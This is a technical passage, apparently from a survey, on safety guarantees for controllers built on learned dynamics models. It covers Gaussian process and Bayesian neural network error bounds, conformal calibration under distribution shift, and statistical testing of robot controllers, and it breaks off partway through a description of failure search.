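If the model's standard deviations are right, about 95% of its predictions should fall within two standard deviations of the true value. For one of the four actions of the two-dimensional system, Reed and colleagues found that only 21% did. Adding a layer to the network or changing the training settings raised the figure above 95%. They could measure this because they had the system's true equations. The synthesis program would have produced a certificate from the faulty model without warning.

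Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, explain why such models can go wrong. Engineers usually fit a kernel by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior assigns to the recorded data. Its logarithm combines a data-fit term with a complexity penalty, which many researchers expected to prevent overfitting. But if the kernel's overall scale and the noise variance are adjustable, the fit term equals −N/2 at the optimum for N data points, whatever the kernel. Only a lower complexity penalty can then improve the marginal likelihood, and a flexible network can achieve this by making all the data points highly correlated.

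In a test with 200 points on a line, the deep kernel overfitted more than an ordinary network with the same layers, giving a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows that the marginal likelihood can grow without limit if the network can map data points arbitrarily close together.

Ober and colleagues found that training on small random batches reduces the problem, and that averaging predictions over many sets of network weights, instead of choosing one set, can avoid it. Reed and colleagues trained their networks in small batches and froze them before fitting the kernel but still got the 21% result, so these precautions aren't always enough.

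### An error that recurs at every step

Even a correct standard deviation for each single prediction can give the wrong probability for a whole run. The real dynamics are one fixed function, so if the model is wrong at some state, it is wrong in the same way each time the system returns there, and usually in a similar way at nearby states. Adding the model's variance to the noise variance at each step treats these errors as independent from one step to the next.

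Suppose the model's error shifts the position by an unknown amount with standard deviation 1 per step. Over 25 steps, independent errors give a standard deviation of 5, while an error that is the same at every step gives 25. If the robot has to end up within 10 units of the predicted position, the probability that it does is 0.95 with independent errors and 0.31 with a constant one.

The error can be larger for tasks without a deadline. Suppose an action has a 0.5 probability of moving the robot out of its starting cell, because the engineer doesn't know whether the motor is strong enough. If the calculation redraws the motor's strength at every step, the robot's probability of leaving the cell within ten steps comes out as 0.999. The real motor is either strong enough at every step or at none, so the probability stays at 0.5.

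Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, compare treating an unknown parameter θ as constant with redrawing it at every step. Their example is the system x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + θ + w(k), where w(k) is noise. The contribution of θ to the long-run standard deviation of x is 20 times the standard deviation of θ if θ is constant, but 3.2 times if it is redrawn. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, also found that earlier work had wrongly assumed that successive predicted states are independent.

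Reed and colleagues' proof has this gap. It establishes the distribution of the next state for one step, then applies a theorem for systems in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. But when f is fixed and unknown, earlier transitions also carry information about the next one. Their assumption that f is a draw from the prior therefore doesn't justify the probability bounds for longer runs.

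Hewing and colleagues keep the error fixed in a simulation by drawing a next state, adding it to the data as if it had been measured, and drawing the following state from the updated process. The simulated run is then consistent with a single function, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of steps.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, draw complete functions and plan inputs that keep the system safe under all of them. They calculate how many functions are needed for at least one to lie within ε of the real dynamics everywhere, with probability at least 1 − δ:

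N ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − e^(−c))

The number c depends on the data, the kernel and ε. With δ = 0.05, the method needs 546 functions for c = 5, about 81,000 for c = 10 and about 1.8 billion for c = 20. It then allows for the remaining error of ε and the noise around each function. The method handles safety constraints in predictive control, but nobody has yet shown how to combine it with an automaton for a general temporal-logic formula.

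### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one set of weights. Each set drawn from the distribution gives a different prediction, and the spread of the predictions is the model's uncertainty. Computing the exact distribution from data is generally intractable, so engineers approximate it.

In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) compute lower bounds on the probability that a Bayesian neural network model reaches a goal within a fixed number of steps while avoiding obstacles. They divide the state space into cells and work backwards from the goal. In their tests, a point mass with four state variables had to move past obstacles within 50 steps. For each cell, the program tried 100 forces and kept the one with the highest lower bound. Synthesis took eight hours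 on 90 logical processor cores.

Compared with a controller from reinforcement learning, synthesis raised the average lower bound from 0.21 to 0.79 on one obstacle course and from 0.19 to 0.71 on the hardest. Success in simulation rose from 79% to 94% and from 82% to 100%, respectively. The paper describes its plotted runs inconsistently, first as runs of the network and elsewhere as runs of the real environment, so the success rates may not test the model error.

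The bounds hold only for the approximate distribution used to compute them. Wicker and colleagues compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, with variational inference, a faster method that tends to understate uncertainty. Variational inference gave uncertainty estimates five to ten times smaller. For the controllers from reinforcement learning, its average lower bound was 0.40, against 0.21 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so choosing the method with the higher bound would have meant choosing the one known for overconfidence. After synthesis, the averages were similar, at 0.76 and 0.79.

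Wicker and colleagues state openly that their calculation redraws the weights at every step, so it too treats a persistent error as fresh noise.

### Error bounds with a stated confidence

An engineer using a Gaussian process can assume a bound on the real system's norm instead of assuming that the system is a draw from the process. The norm measures how large and how uneven a function is relative to the kernel. For a weighted sum of kernels centred at points x₁, …, xₙ, with weights αᵢ, the squared norm is Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

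Prajapat and colleagues note that a function drawn from the process has, with probability 1, no finite norm of this kind. A system that meets one of these assumptions will therefore usually violate the other.

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, assume a norm of at most B and noise that never exceeds a known size. At each state, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction error is then at most

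sd(x) · √(B² − c) + √(λ(x)/2 · ln(2/δ))

where sd(x) is the model's standard deviation, c is a lower limit on how much of the squared norm the data already account for, and λ(x) measures how much the noise in the recordings can affect the prediction. They also prove a looser bound that holds with certainty. In the example with a single noise-free recording and ℓ = 1, c is 1 and the noise term is zero. At x = 0.5, the error is at most 0.81 if B = 2 and at most 4.7 if B = 10.

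They compared the bounds with the true errors, adding the errors of all state variables and averaging over 10,000 test points:

| System | Kernel | True error | Bound with 95% confidence | Certain bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-D car | squared exponential | 0.10 | 1.13 | 1.96 |
| 3-D car | deep | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 5-D car | squared exponential | 0.51 | 5.60 | 10.33 |
| 5-D car | deep | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.48 |

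The deep kernel's bounds are small enough for synthesis, but they rely on the same B as the plain kernel. Reed and colleagues argue that this is reasonable but do not prove it. If the network gives two states the same features while the real system treats them differently, the system has no finite norm for the deep kernel, so no value of B is large enough.

B serves the same purpose as the earlier Lipschitz constant and is just as hard to obtain. Reed and colleagues write that an existing technique can bound it formally. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) argue in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that reasonable prior knowledge is not generally enough to derive such a bound, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also finds it unclear how to derive one in practice. Finite data give only a lower limit on the norm, because the smallest-norm function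 through the recorded points never has a larger norm than the real function.

Wenzel and colleagues compute this lower limit for denser and denser sets of points and extrapolate the trend. Their theory shows how fast the gap closes for a sufficiently smooth function. The method needs noise-free samples and excludes the squared exponential kernel, the one used in the table. The result is still an estimate because the trend could change between the sampled points.

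Synthesis also needs a bound that holds at all states of a cell at once, whereas the 95% bound holds at each state separately. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) takes the largest bound in a cell and gives it the same confidence for the whole cell, which doesn't follow. It also multiplies the confidence into every transition probability, which again treats one persistent failure as a series of independent ones. The certain bound avoids both problems, because an adversary that can choose any error within it can also repeat the same error forever.

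Their method computes a shield, a set of permitted actions that keeps another controller safe. They tested it on a simulated satellite with six state variables and 35 actions, using 125,000 transitions per action. The method took 17 hours to build the abstraction and certified 59.6% of its cells for two one-minute steps. When the requirement was to stay safe forever, it found no safe action in any cell. Yet 1,000 shielded satellites all survived ten simulated orbits under random commands, while every unshielded one failed. This is good evidence for the shield over ten orbits, but the certificate covers only two minutes.

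Newer methods require different assumptions from the engineer. In *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) learn the distribution of the next state directly, include the learning error in the abstraction, and test the method on a temperature-control benchmark. *DARSY* (2026) presents a general software tool for building abstractions from data and describes methods whose only assumption about the dynamics is a known Lipschitz constant.

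### Checking the stated uncertainty

An engineer can test a model's standard deviations on recordings not used in training, by counting how many predictions lie within two standard deviations of the result. Each action and state variable needs its own count. If six of the car's seven actions had 95% coverage and the other had 21%, the overall figure would be 84%, which hides the poor coverage for that one action. Separate counts near obstacles and along the planned route also help, because a few large errors matter most there.

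Noise can hide a model's overconfidence. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.1, the model's estimated standard deviation is 0.01, and its real error is 0.05, five times that estimate. If the engineer compares predictions with single noisy recordings and allows for the noise, coverage is still 93%. Repeating the same transition 100 times and averaging reduces the noise to 0.01, so the error becomes visible. Where exact repetition is impossible, the engineer can average the prediction errors within a small area, which reduces the noise but not a persistent model error.

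The same recordings can test predictions over a whole run. The engineer simulates the system many times on the recorded inputs, first with the method of Hewing and colleagues, which keeps the function fixed within each run, and then with fresh errors at every step. If the real runs often leave the range of the fresh-error simulations but stay within the range of the fixed-function simulations, the abstraction's probabilities are too optimistic.

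If a check fails and the engineer changes the network until it passes, the test recordings have become part of the training process, so the final check needs new recordings. Conformal prediction can also use new recordings to widen intervals that are too narrow.

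## Calibrating the model error on data from the real system

Engineers who don't want to rely on a Lipschitz constant or a kernel can measure the network's errors on fresh recordings and compute a bound from them. Conformal prediction does this without assumptions about the network or the shape of the error distribution, but it assumes that the next case comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A newly synthesised controller usually breaks that assumption.

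### From measured errors to a bound

The engineer sets aside K recordings that played no part in training and computes the network's error on each. For a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, the engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recordings and δ = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error.

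This works because, if the 99 recorded errors and the error of the next, unseen case are all independent draws from one distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them. It is therefore among the 95 smallest with probability 0.95, and in that case it can't exceed the 95th smallest recorded error.

The bound's position in the sorted list of errors can't be larger than K, the number of recordings. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) derives from this that the engineer needs at least (1 − δ)/δ recordings. A 95% bound (δ = 0.05) needs at least 19, and with exactly 19 the bound is the largest recorded error. With fewer, there is no finite 95% bound.

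Noise is less of a problem for calibration than for smoothness-based bounds, which need the model error on its own. The engineer can compare predictions with single noisy recordings, and the resulting bound covers model error and noise together. Synthesis can then treat their sum as one disturbance, although the bound will never be much smaller than the noise.

### Single steps or whole runs

A guarantee about a run needs a bound that holds at every step. The engineer can bound each step separately and divide the total risk among the steps. For 20 steps and a total risk of 5%, each step gets a risk of 0.25%, and a bound at that level takes at least 399 runs. Some methods also bound each state variable separately, which divides the risk further.

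The alternative is to record only the largest error in each run and treat it as one case:

| What the engineer bounds | Risk for each bound | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Error at one chosen step | 5% | 19 |
| Error at each of 20 steps | 0.25% | 399 |
| Error at each of 20 steps, for each of 6 state variables | 0.042% | 2,399 |
| Largest error in a run of 20 steps | 5% | 19 |

The 20 steps of one run don't count as 20 cases, because they depend on each other. If separate runs are independent, their largest errors are too.

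If errors grow along the run, using the largest error gives the early steps a larger margin than they need. For example, if the typical error is 0.01 m after one step and 0.2 m after 20, the late steps determine the bound. The engineer can correct for this by dividing each error by the typical error for its step before taking the largest. If calibration then gives a factor of 1.5, the bound is 0.015 m after one step and 0.3 m after 20. The typical errors have to come from data outside the calibration runs. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, learn the weights for scaling the errors while they train the network.

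### What the probability covers

The 95% is an average over new cases and over the calibration data, so the bound from a particular set of calibration data can cover fewer than 95% of new cases. With 19 recordings, the chance that the bound covers fewer than 90% is 0.9¹⁹ = 0.135, or about one in seven. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident that the largest recorded error covers at least 95% of new cases needs 59 recordings, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

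The 95% is also an average over runs, so the bound can fail more often in some states than in others. If 4% of runs cross the oil patch on the factory floor, a correct 95% bound can fail on every one of them. As Lindemann and colleagues note, a bound that holds with the chosen probability for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions. The engineer can train a second network to predict the size of the error and calibrate a factor that multiplies its output. This makes the bound wider where the second network predicts a larger error, but the 95% is still an average.

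A conformal bound can't simply replace the covering bound in a grid-based synthesis program, which needs a limit for every cell and action. Calibrating each of the 70,000 cell-action combinations in the car example of Adams and colleagues separately, with a total risk of 5%, would require 1.4 million recordings per combination, or about 98 billion in all. Even then, each bound would describe an average state in its cell, while the controller might keep entering the cell at the point where the model error is largest.

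### From calibration errors to a margin in the specification

Conformal bounds fit more easily with synthesis that works on predicted trajectories. Suppose a robot has 20 steps to come within 0.5 m of the centre of D, and must stay out of the keep-out zone throughout. In STL, with distances in metres, the task is

G[0,20](distance to zone ≥ 0) ∧ F[0,20](0.5 − distance to centre of D ≥ 0)

The engineer records 39 runs and notes the largest distance between the real and the predicted position in each. The three largest of these distances are 0.11, 0.14 and 0.31 m. The 95% bound is the value at position ⌈40 × 0.95⌉ = 38 when the distances are sorted from smallest to largest, which is 0.14 m.

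L_μ is 1 for both distances, so a gap of 0.14 m can lower the score by at most 0.14. The synthesis program therefore searches for a plan that stays at least 0.14 m from the zone and comes within 0.36 m of the centre of D. The earlier plan, with a score of 0.1, does not meet this requirement. If the program finds a plan with a predicted score of 0.20, the real score is at least 0.06 with probability 0.95, provided the new run deviates from its prediction the way the recorded ones did.

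*Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tightens STL scores in this way for groups of robots with shared tasks, using Lipschitz constants and conformal regions for the error. An engineer can also calibrate the score directly. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) trains a model to predict a system's STL score from parameters such as sensor errors, then calibrates the difference between the predicted and actual scores. If the resulting interval lies above zero, the system satisfies the formula with the chosen probability. If the interval contains zero, the method splits the parameter range and repeats the procedure on each part, where the model is usually more accurate. The method covers all of STL, but it takes the controller as given, so it can verify a design but not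 produce one.

Lindemann and colleagues give an example in which the condition on new runs is easy to meet. A robot has to come within 0.6 of two locations measured only by noisy sensors. They calibrate a bound on the sensor error and subtract it from the 0.6 tolerance when planning. Over 500 repetitions for each calibration size, the 95% bound held 96.3% of the time with 100 calibration cases, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. The sensor errors don't depend on where the robot drives, so the bound stays valid for any plan, but the error of a learned model usually does depend on where the system goes.

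### The new controller changes the errors

The engineer needs the error bound to build the controller, but the controller determines which states the system visits and therefore how large the errors are. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car and a pedestrian. Recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car give a bound on how far they stray from a predicted path. If the planner uses the bound to drive faster, people behave differently, and the bound no longer applies.

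A later paper on safety filters by the same group, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), constructs an example in which calibration makes a safe system unsafe. The model is dx/dt = u, but the real system is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so the input acts in the opposite direction. The system is safe while x ≥ 0 and starts at a random point between 0 and 1.

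During calibration, the controller always applies u = −0.3. The real x rises, so every run is safe. The largest model error in a run of two time units is below 1.34 with probability 0.9. The new controller chooses inputs under which the model predicts that x falls no faster than 0.5x, even after subtracting an error of 1.34. This gives u = 1.34 − 0.5x, which raises x in the model but lowers it in the real system. Every run becomes unsafe within 0.7 time units. The error reaches about 2.7, twice the 90% bound.

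The example is extreme. An engineer would probably notice that the measured error was more than four times the input and fix the model. But the conformal calculation does not reveal the problem, because the bound is correct for the controller that produced the data.

### Measuring the gap under random inputs

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the error on two kinds of real robot, small wheeled robots and a four-legged one. They modeled both as a unicycle with known equations. They sent each robot to a random position, applied a random input and compared the next state with the model's prediction. The method needs only the model's predictions, so it would also work with a neural network.

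The gap is the largest error in N samples. By the same arithmetic as in the example with 59 recordings, it covers a share 1 − ε of new samples with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For the wheeled robots, 600 samples gave a gap of 0.198, which covers 99.5% of cases with 95% confidence. A larger set of 2,400 samples was consistent with this. For the four-legged robot, 100 samples were enough to cover 97% of cases with the same confidence.

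They then tested candidate controllers in simulation, adding a random disturbance no larger than the gap at every step. A controller passed if it was safe and reached a goal in at least 99% of random scenarios, again with 95% confidence. On hardware, the controllers that passed succeeded in all 40 runs on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one. With 95% confidence, the hardware results alone imply success rates above 93% for the wheeled robots and 74% for the four-legged one.

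The theorems guarantee less about the hardware than these runs suggest. A run can last 200 steps, over which a 0.5% risk at each step adds up to 100%. The simulated disturbances are independent from step to step, unlike a persistent model error. The wheeled robot moves less than 0.007 m per step, so an adversary allowed a position error of 0.198 m could stop it. But the gap combines position and heading in one number, so much of it may be heading error.

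Akella and colleagues measured the gap under random states and inputs and made no allowance for the shift to the new controller, in effect assuming it was zero. Their verification step accepts any score that is non-negative exactly when a run is good, including an STL score, but their robots only had to avoid obstacles and reach a goal.

### Allowing for a chosen amount of shift

Hashemi and colleagues include the shift as a number τ. Their method analyses a system that engineers can simulate but have no usable equations for:

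1. Record runs of the simulator from random starting states.
2. Train a network to predict all the states of a run from its starting state.
3. Enclose the network's outputs for the whole set of starting states with a neural network verifier.
4. Calibrate the network's error on further simulated runs and widen the enclosure by the result.

Training on the mean squared error can leave a few runs with very large errors, and those runs determine the bound. The network is therefore trained to lower a chosen quantile of the error, such as the 95th percentile, instead of the average.

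The bound has to hold on the real system, where errors may follow a different distribution than in simulation. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most τ, the probability of exceeding the bound can rise by at most τ. To keep that probability at or below 5% on the real system when τ = 0.03, the engineer calibrates for 2% in simulation, which takes at least 49 runs instead of the 19 needed for 5%. With the same 5% target, no finite bound exists if τ is 0.05 or more.

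The user chooses τ, and the method doesn't measure it. An engineer could estimate it from real runs, but could then calibrate on those runs directly. A small τ may be reasonable for a good simulator and an unchanged controller. A small τ would not help in the example with the reversed input, where the old and new errors don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1. The method covers safety over a fixed number of steps, and it analyses a given system without producing a controller.

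### Recalibrating after every update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the controller gradually. In each round, they run the current controller, which uses margin rⱼ, and calibrate the error to get a bound q. The next margin r has to satisfy

r ≥ q + κ · |r − rⱼ|

where κ limits how much the error in a run can change when the margin changes. The last term covers the shift from the old controller to the new one.

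For example, suppose the current margin is 0.50, the measured bound is 0.20 and κ = 0.25. The smallest allowed margin is then 0.26, since 0.20 + 0.25 × (0.50 − 0.26) = 0.26. Moving straight to 0.20 would not be safe, because the new controller behaves differently from the one that produced the data. The next round starts from 0.26 with new data. If κ is below 1/3, the margins settle close to the value at which the controller's margin equals its error bound.

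The engineer measures q but derives κ from Lipschitz constants of the real system, the model and the controller, so the method needs the same kind of assumption as the covering bound. The limit also grows exponentially with the length of the run. If κ is 1 or more and the measured bound exceeds the current margin, no new margin meets the condition. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data when the calculated value is too cautious, but this estimate again requires extrapolating from the recorded cases.

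The 2026 paper covers staying safe and settling at a target point. It assumes that the controller changes smoothly with the state and the margin, which excludes lookup tables from grid synthesis. The 2025 version for planning defines safety as a condition on whole trajectories. In principle that condition could be a positive STL score, although the paper applies the method to avoiding collisions with a pedestrian and to a quadcopter. The method also needs a margin that is safe in the first round, such as one that assumes the pedestrian stays within 2 m of the predicted path.

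### Giving nearby data more weight

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* plans through regions where the model has no training data. At each planned state and input, it weights a calibration point at distance d by ρ^d, with ρ between 0 and 1, so nearby errors count more. A neural network predicts the shape of the error region, and calibration sets its size. The planner then computes a tube around its path that contains the effects of all errors in that region, and keeps the whole tube away from obstacles.

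The plans cover 15 steps with a total risk of 10%, or 0.67% per step. A finite bound at that risk would need 149 unweighted calibration points, so when the points are weighted, their weights must add up to at least 149. Far from the data, the engineer has to set ρ close to 1 to keep the bound finite, which gives more influence to distant points that may be poor evidence about the planned state.

The guarantee's deduction for distribution shift is calculated by assuming that the total variation distance between error distributions grows at most in proportion to the distance between the points. If the total variation distance grows by 0.1 per unit of distance and the weighted average distance between points is 0.05, the deduction is 0.01 per step, or 0.15 over the plan. This lowers the guaranteed probability from 0.90 to 0.75, before another deduction for the width of the tube.

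Nobody measures the rate of 0.1, so the size of the shift is again an assumption. The systems in the paper have no noise, so any difference between two errors, however small, gives a total variation distance of 1. The assumption therefore makes sense only if the unknown error function is treated as random, as in a Gaussian process.

In one test, a simulated car had to drive between two regions with recorded data, through a gap with none, where steering and acceleration were different. The method succeeded in all 10 runs. A version with a fixed error shape failed once, and a planner without error bounds failed twice. On a quadcopter with 12 state variables, the method succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and the planner without bounds in 4. One of the method's two failures was numerical and caused no collision. With so few runs, chance could explain these differences.

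A more informative test of the bounds started the car outside the recorded region. The car's errors at first fell outside the calibrated regions, and returned inside only after the planner had added new observations to the calibration data. The bounds therefore failed when the car entered the unknown region, where they were most needed. None of these tests used a general temporal-logic formula.

### Calibrating the finished controller

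The shift disappears if the engineer fixes the controller before calibrating. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), Ma, Kantaros and colleagues train a model and a policy together. In each round, they collect new runs with the latest policy, retrain the model on them and update the policy. The training loss rewards performance, small error intervals and predicted safety. They increase the number of steps over which the policy has to be safe as training succeeds.

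Once the policy is final, the program uses 1,000 runs to calibrate the model's error at every step. It then predicts runs from 2,000 new starting states and checks whether the error regions around the predicted states avoid all unsafe states. The method doesn't use a grid, so it can handle large systems. The largest of the seven simulated test settings has 72 dimensions.

For balancing a pole on a cart, the method certified useful safety probabilities for at least 50 steps, while none of the five other training methods allowed this beyond 20 steps. On two drone tasks, two of the other methods did about as well on safety, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

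Ma and colleagues also compared separate bounds for each step with a single bound for the whole run. The results were mostly the same, but the separate bounds were better for one drone. At a total risk of 10%, 1,000 runs are enough to bound up to 100 steps separately. Whole-run calibration needs fewer runs, but it doesn't necessarily give tighter bounds when data are plentiful.

Their theorem multiplies the share of starting states that pass, less an allowance for sampling error, by 0.9 for the calibration and 0.95 for the confidence level. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the certified probability is only 0.83. The theorem also assumes that the error bound holds with probability 0.9 from every fixed starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. Adding the chances of failure instead of multiplying the chances of success avoids this assumption.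 The certified probability is then 0.82 if all the starting states pass, and 0.42 instead of 0.49 if 60% of them do.

Ma and colleagues take the calibration runs from the policy they certify, so they neither measure nor assume a shift. This requires running an uncertified policy on the real system many times. If the certificate is too weak and the engineer retrains the policy, the calibration has to be repeated. The paper covers only safety, but a bound on the gap over a whole run would work just as well with an STL score, as in the factory example.

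The engineer can also use such runs directly, without a model or a reachability calculation. If 1,000 runs of the finished policy contain no violation, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of new runs will be safe, which is much better than 83%. The model is more useful for identifying, before any real runs, the starting states from which the policy is likely to fail. It could also reduce the number of real runs needed if a bound measured under one controller carried over to the next, but each method that allows for this needs an assumption about the size of the shift.

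## Testing the finished controller and monitoring it in use

An engineer can test a finished controller on the real system without a bound on the model error, because each recorded run either satisfies the formula or violates it. The results apply only to runs like those in the test, and a small test with no violations does not show that violations are rare.

### How much a perfect record proves

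If the controller succeeds with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability pⁿ. This is less than 5% when p is below 0.05^(1/n), so after n successes in n runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.861 |
| 50 | 0.942 |
| 100 | 0.970 |
| 299 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |

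By the Clopper–Pearson method, showing a success rate of at least 0.99 takes 299 runs if none fail and 473 if one fails. Showing a rate of at least 0.999 takes 2,995 runs without a failure. For 20 successes in 20 runs, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2% instead of 86.1%, because it splits the 5% risk between a lower and an upper limit.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that the bound doesn't depend on the number of state variables or on how the controller works. A robot arm too complex for any grid needs no more test runs than a cart. They also note that roboticists commonly test with fewer than 50 runs, which is too few to confirm a certified probability of 0.95 even if every run succeeds.

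Vincent and colleagues get a tighter bound by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. After 20 successes in 20 runs, a draw of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.891, but any draw above 0.95 gives a bound of 1. The bound holds in 95% of repeated tests, but few engineers would accept a safety figure that depends on a random draw.

The simulated arm of Liu and colleagues succeeded in 100 of 100 runs, so the lower bound on its success rate is 0.970 at 95% confidence. Their three ground robots succeeded in 20 of 20, which gives a lower bound of 0.861. Robots that fail in one run out of seven would still succeed in all 20 runs about one time in twenty.

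### Which runs the bound covers

The bound applies to the distribution of starting conditions in the test. Every run of the simulated arm started with each joint within 0.1 radians of a single pose, so the 0.970 is no evidence about other poses. Even within the tested range, it is an average. If the controller always fails from 1% of the starting states, 100 random runs miss all of those states with probability 0.37.

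A run also has to last long enough to show whether the formula holds. A thousand one-minute runs give no evidence that the system stays safe in the second minute. If the task is "eventually reach D" without a deadline, the engineer has to choose a time limit and count unfinished runs as failures.

Independent runs are easiest to arrange in a simulator. *CORE-RL* (2026) draws a new starting state and new noise for each run, and resets the simulator so that no hidden state carries over. On hardware, runs may share an operator, a setup or a warm motor. Suppose an engineer makes 20 runs on each of five days and all 100 succeed. If each day's floor condition decides whether the robot succeeds that day, the 100 successes count as only five, and the lower bound on the probability of success is 0.549 instead of 0.970.

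The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a stricter protocol from one robotics team, which does 50 hardware runs and 200 simulated runs for each task and condition. The runs are in random order, and the evaluators don't know which controller is running. Simulated runs can partly replace hardware runs if the two give similar outcomes from the same starting conditions. According to the survey, this saves up to a quarter of the hardware runs when the outcomes are strongly correlated, and none when they are nearly uncorrelated.

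### Tuning after a test

Suppose an engineer tests a controller 20 times, adjusts it after any failure, and tests the new version on 20 new runs. If every version has a true success rate of 0.86, each passes all 20 runs with probability 0.049. After ten versions, the chance that at least one has passed is about 40%. The engineer would then report a 95% lower bound of 0.861 on the success rate, although the true rate is 0.86.

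Reusing the same starting states is worse, because the adjustments can fit those particular states. Vincent and colleagues advise writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting states before the first run. The bound no longer holds if testers stop once enough runs have succeeded, or if they test while the light is fading at sunset.

In *Risk-Constrained MPPI Tuning with Update-Aware MA-ES Racing*, Kimiaei, Khalili-Amirabadi and Jalaeian-Farimani (2026) tune a robot controller on noisy simulated trials, freeze it, and then assess it with a separate set of trials whose size is fixed in advance. They limit their confidence statements to the scenarios they sample and make no claim about safety on hardware.

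An engineer who expects several attempts can also divide the 5% risk among them. With ten attempts, each gets 0.5%, and showing a success rate of at least 0.861 takes 36 successful runs instead of 20. Liu and colleagues tested their arm after each of five training cycles. If we treat these as five attempts, the bound for the final policy falls only from 0.970 to 0.955, because 100 runs keep the correction small.

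### Certified and measured success

A test can also refute a certificate. If a controller succeeds with its certified probability of 0.95, four or more failures in 20 runs would occur with probability 0.016. An engineer who sees four failures should conclude that the certificate doesn't hold for the real system, or that the test conditions differ from those the certificate assumes.

Running the controller on both the learned model and the real system helps to explain why test results differ from the guarantee. If the controller succeeds on the model far more often than the proof guarantees, the abstraction is too cautious. If it succeeds on the model but not on the real system, the cause is model error.

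*Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions* (ten Voorde, 2024), a Delft master's thesis supervised by Adams and Laurenti, makes this three-way comparison. It applies the method of Adams and colleagues to a simulated cart that balances a pole. The simulator's equations describe a real laboratory rig, but the thesis includes no hardware tests. Three networks learned how the cart behaves under three feedback controllers, which push it right, push it left or add no push. The task was to reach a target region within two seconds without leaving the permitted range.

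In one experiment, ten Voorde verified the controller without a push. The thesis examines a low-speed slice of the 25,600-cell grid. No cell in the slice had a proven success probability of 0.95. But when ten Voorde ran the controller from 2,048 starting states drawn from each cell, many cells had a success rate of 1.0 on both the network and the simulator. In cells with partial success, the two rates usually differed by less than 0.1, and the simulator's rate was more often the lower.

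The coarse grid was therefore a major problem here, while model error was minor. Each cell was 0.0625 m wide in position and 0.45 m/s wide in speed. Over a 0.1 s step, the range of speeds within a cell adds 0.045 m to the range of positions, so the next position can lie anywhere in an interval 1.7 cells wide. The adversary can exploit this uncertainty at every step. The linear bounds on the network added further slack.

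In the other experiment, the program synthesised a strategy for switching among the three controllers. Abstraction took 77 minutes and synthesis 12. Again, no cell in the slice reached 0.95. The resulting controller's success rate was at most 0.37 on the network and 0.38 on the simulator, and near zero in most cells. All the plotted runs failed, and the controller switched rapidly in no clear pattern. A likely reason is that in many cells the proven probability was zero for every action, so the program had no basis for choosing between them.

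The thesis shows close agreement between the network and the simulator, and concludes that the guarantees are relevant to the actual system. However, it does not test any guarantee of success, because none of the cells it examined had one. The model's noise term, which had to represent the model error, was also about a third smaller than the largest one-step errors in the thesis's tables.

Methods that allow for model error have done better. Reed and colleagues simulated a car with a deep-kernel model, and it succeeded in all 1,000 runs, compared with a guaranteed rate of at least 0.979. Akella and colleagues' hardware runs also all succeeded, but there were too few to confirm the guaranteed rate of 0.99. No one appears to have published a hardware test of a controller certified to succeed with high probability on a plain neural network model.

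### Searching for failures with a learned model

Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If one run in 10,000 violates the formula, an engineer needs about 7,000 random runs for an even chance of seeing a violation. A learned model can direct the search, as in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*. The system under test includes its controller, and the search chooses the signals that the controller has to respond to:

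1. Run the system once with a random input and record the result.
2. Train a neural differential equation, a network that predicts how fast the state changes, on all the recordings.
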